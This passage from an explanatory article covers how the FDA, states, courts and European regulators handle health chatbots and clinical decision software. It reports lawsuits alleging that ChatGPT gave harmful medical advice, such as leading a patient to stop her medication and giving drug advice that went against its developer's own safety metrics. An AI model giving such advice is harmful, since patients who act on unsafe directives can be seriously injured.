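|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows the guidelines behind them | Clinician | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Clinician | No enforcement of the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
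| Raises an alarm about possible sepsis | Clinician | Device: gives a specific, time-critical directive |
| Calculates an insulin dose before a meal | Patient | Device: the user is not a professional, and the decision is time-critical |

The FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some patient software that meets the definition but that it considers low-risk, a policy known as enforcement discretion. It issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. The FDA's leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation, as in the antibiotic example, applies to software for clinicians.

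On the day the first version came out, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that if something is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", "we're not going to ...", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He added that the agency would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health the next day.

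Makary's remark is hard to reconcile with the guidance. A chatbot that explains what potassium does is providing information, but if it reads a patient's potassium result and tells her she can wait until Monday, it is giving her a recommendation, which the guidance treats as a device function. Makary also said, while discussing wearables, that he didn't want people to change their medicines because of a mere screening tool or estimate. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT led their daughter to stop taking her medication.

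The FDA still has not resolved this. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper was not guidance and did not propose any change of policy. The paper suggests judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that defines a word would rank low on both scales, while one that changes an insulin dose would rank high.

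The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper doesn't address the first question, whether a given function is a device at all. The firm expects formal policy could take months or several years. The FDA says manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it. So if a company builds a medical device on GPT-5.6, the FDA's review of that device wouldn't cover ordinary ChatGPT.

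### For and against device approval

The best argument for approval is that someone other than the developer would have to see evidence of safety before millions of people used the product. OpenAI now decides which tests to run and which results to publish. With approval, the developer would also have to report serious injuries, which would fill part of the gap in the records of harm. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

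Some evidence suggests that approval is feasible. UpDoc, a clinical AI company, received FDA clearance in December 2025 for diabetes software that talks to patients through an LLM, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Patients report their data by voice or text and receive new instructions under a treatment plan that their clinician has set. But this is a much narrower task than answering any health question from anyone. Months after the clearance, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The two accounts conflict, unless the agency doesn't count UpDoc's product as such a device, perhaps because the clinician sets the plan.

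Opponents argue that the old process doesn't suit software that changes constantly. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Makary said it would be inappropriate for the FDA to "put a rubber stamp on something" in an evolving market, and preferred to let doctors choose among competing products. But competition works best when buyers can judge quality, and patients who can't recognise a bad answer can't choose the chatbot that gives fewer of them.

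Cost and access are better arguments against requiring approval. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites an estimate that AI could save 5 to 10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. That estimate covers AI throughout healthcare, so it is weak evidence about chatbots for patients. The article's stronger point is that people already upload their test results to ChatGPT for a second opinion. If the FDA required approval, a company might remove its health features instead of applying. People would then ask the same questions of a chatbot that knew less about them.

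Approval based on medical claims could also reward the wrong companies. A developer that trains its model with physicians and advertises this would need approval, while a rival that never mentions health could answer the same questions without approval. The FDA could avoid this by relying more on how people are known to use a product, but it would then have to explain why search engines are exempt.

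The FDA could require evidence for a chatbot's advice about doses or about whether to seek emergency care, and leave general explanations unregulated. Its policy for products with several functions already allows it to assess a device function separately from the rest. OpenAI has made this harder by merging its health features into ordinary chats, where one reply may contain both kinds of answer. The FDA would have to define a function by what the chatbot does, since the health features no longer have a separate tab.

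The agency is also considering how to test software that can face an almost unlimited range of questions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes a "competency-based approach", partly inspired by how doctors qualify. Doctors sit exams, work under supervision and remain accountable afterwards. Exams alone would be a poor guide for chatbots, as the Oxford trial showed, and supervised use with real patients would be more informative. In the United States, the states license doctors. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

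The FDA received hundreds of comments on its paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, broadly supports the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The framework won't cover consumer chatbots if the FDA decides that they fall outside that definition.

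### State laws and lawsuits

States have been more active than Congress. The Petrie-Flom Center article counts more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states, most of them narrow laws on transparency, consumer protection or child safety. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. Such laws can stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor or therapist, but they don't require it to recognise a blood clot. Their future is uncertain because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers onerous.

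Lawsuits may therefore put pressure on developers sooner than regulation does. Several plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters makes this accusation. Wan's parents make it too, as Law360 reported, and so do Sam Nelson's. The claim is intuitively appealing when a chatbot sets out a schedule for reducing a drug. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a doctor, as The Next Web reported. Licensing laws generally regulate people, so a court would have to decide whether a company can break them through software that talks like a doctor but never claims to be one.

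Nelson's parents also bring more conventional claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law. These look more promising because they don't depend on whether a program can practise medicine. A failure-to-warn claim concerns whether OpenAI told users enough about the danger, so a clear notice could help the company. A design claim often depends on whether a safer design was feasible. The parents argue in the complaint that ChatGPT's drug advice went against OpenAI's own safety metrics, which, if true, suggests that the company knew what safer behaviour looked like. OpenAI usually replies that newer versions do better, but this may not help it much here, because a jury may wonder why the improvement came later if it was already possible when the user was asking for advice.

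The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice caused the injury, which is difficult in all three cases. Lawsuits also come after the harm and favour people whose families kept the chats. But a large award could persuade developers to make changes that no regulator has ordered, including overcautious ones, such as telling every user with a headache to go to hospital.

The European Union and the United Kingdom also regulate software largely by the purpose its maker declares. EU rules require an outside assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and have no equivalent of the American exemption for clinicians' software. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said in 2023 that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. European rules are therefore stricter than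 American ones for products with a declared medical purpose, but they leave much the same gap for ordinary chatbots.

### ECRI's work with the FDA

The contract that Schabacker announced in November gives ECRI a formal part in the FDA's work on AI. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how AI-enabled devices perform over time in clinical use. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals, according to Health Data Management.

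This could help because a device can pass its tests before sale and then do worse on a different hospital's patients or after a software update. It would also support the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an approach that is safe only if the monitoring works.

As Schabacker described it, however, the contract concerns AI-enabled devices, and the FDA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots as devices. The work therefore probably won't directly address the hazard that ECRI ranked first. ECRI could reuse some of the methods, such as asking a chatbot the same questions after every update. But a framework that relies on hospitals can only measure the AI use that hospitals can monitor. It might detect that an AI tool for reading X-rays has become less accurate, but not that a nurse on the same ward is using her own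 phone to ask ChatGPT about an electrode.
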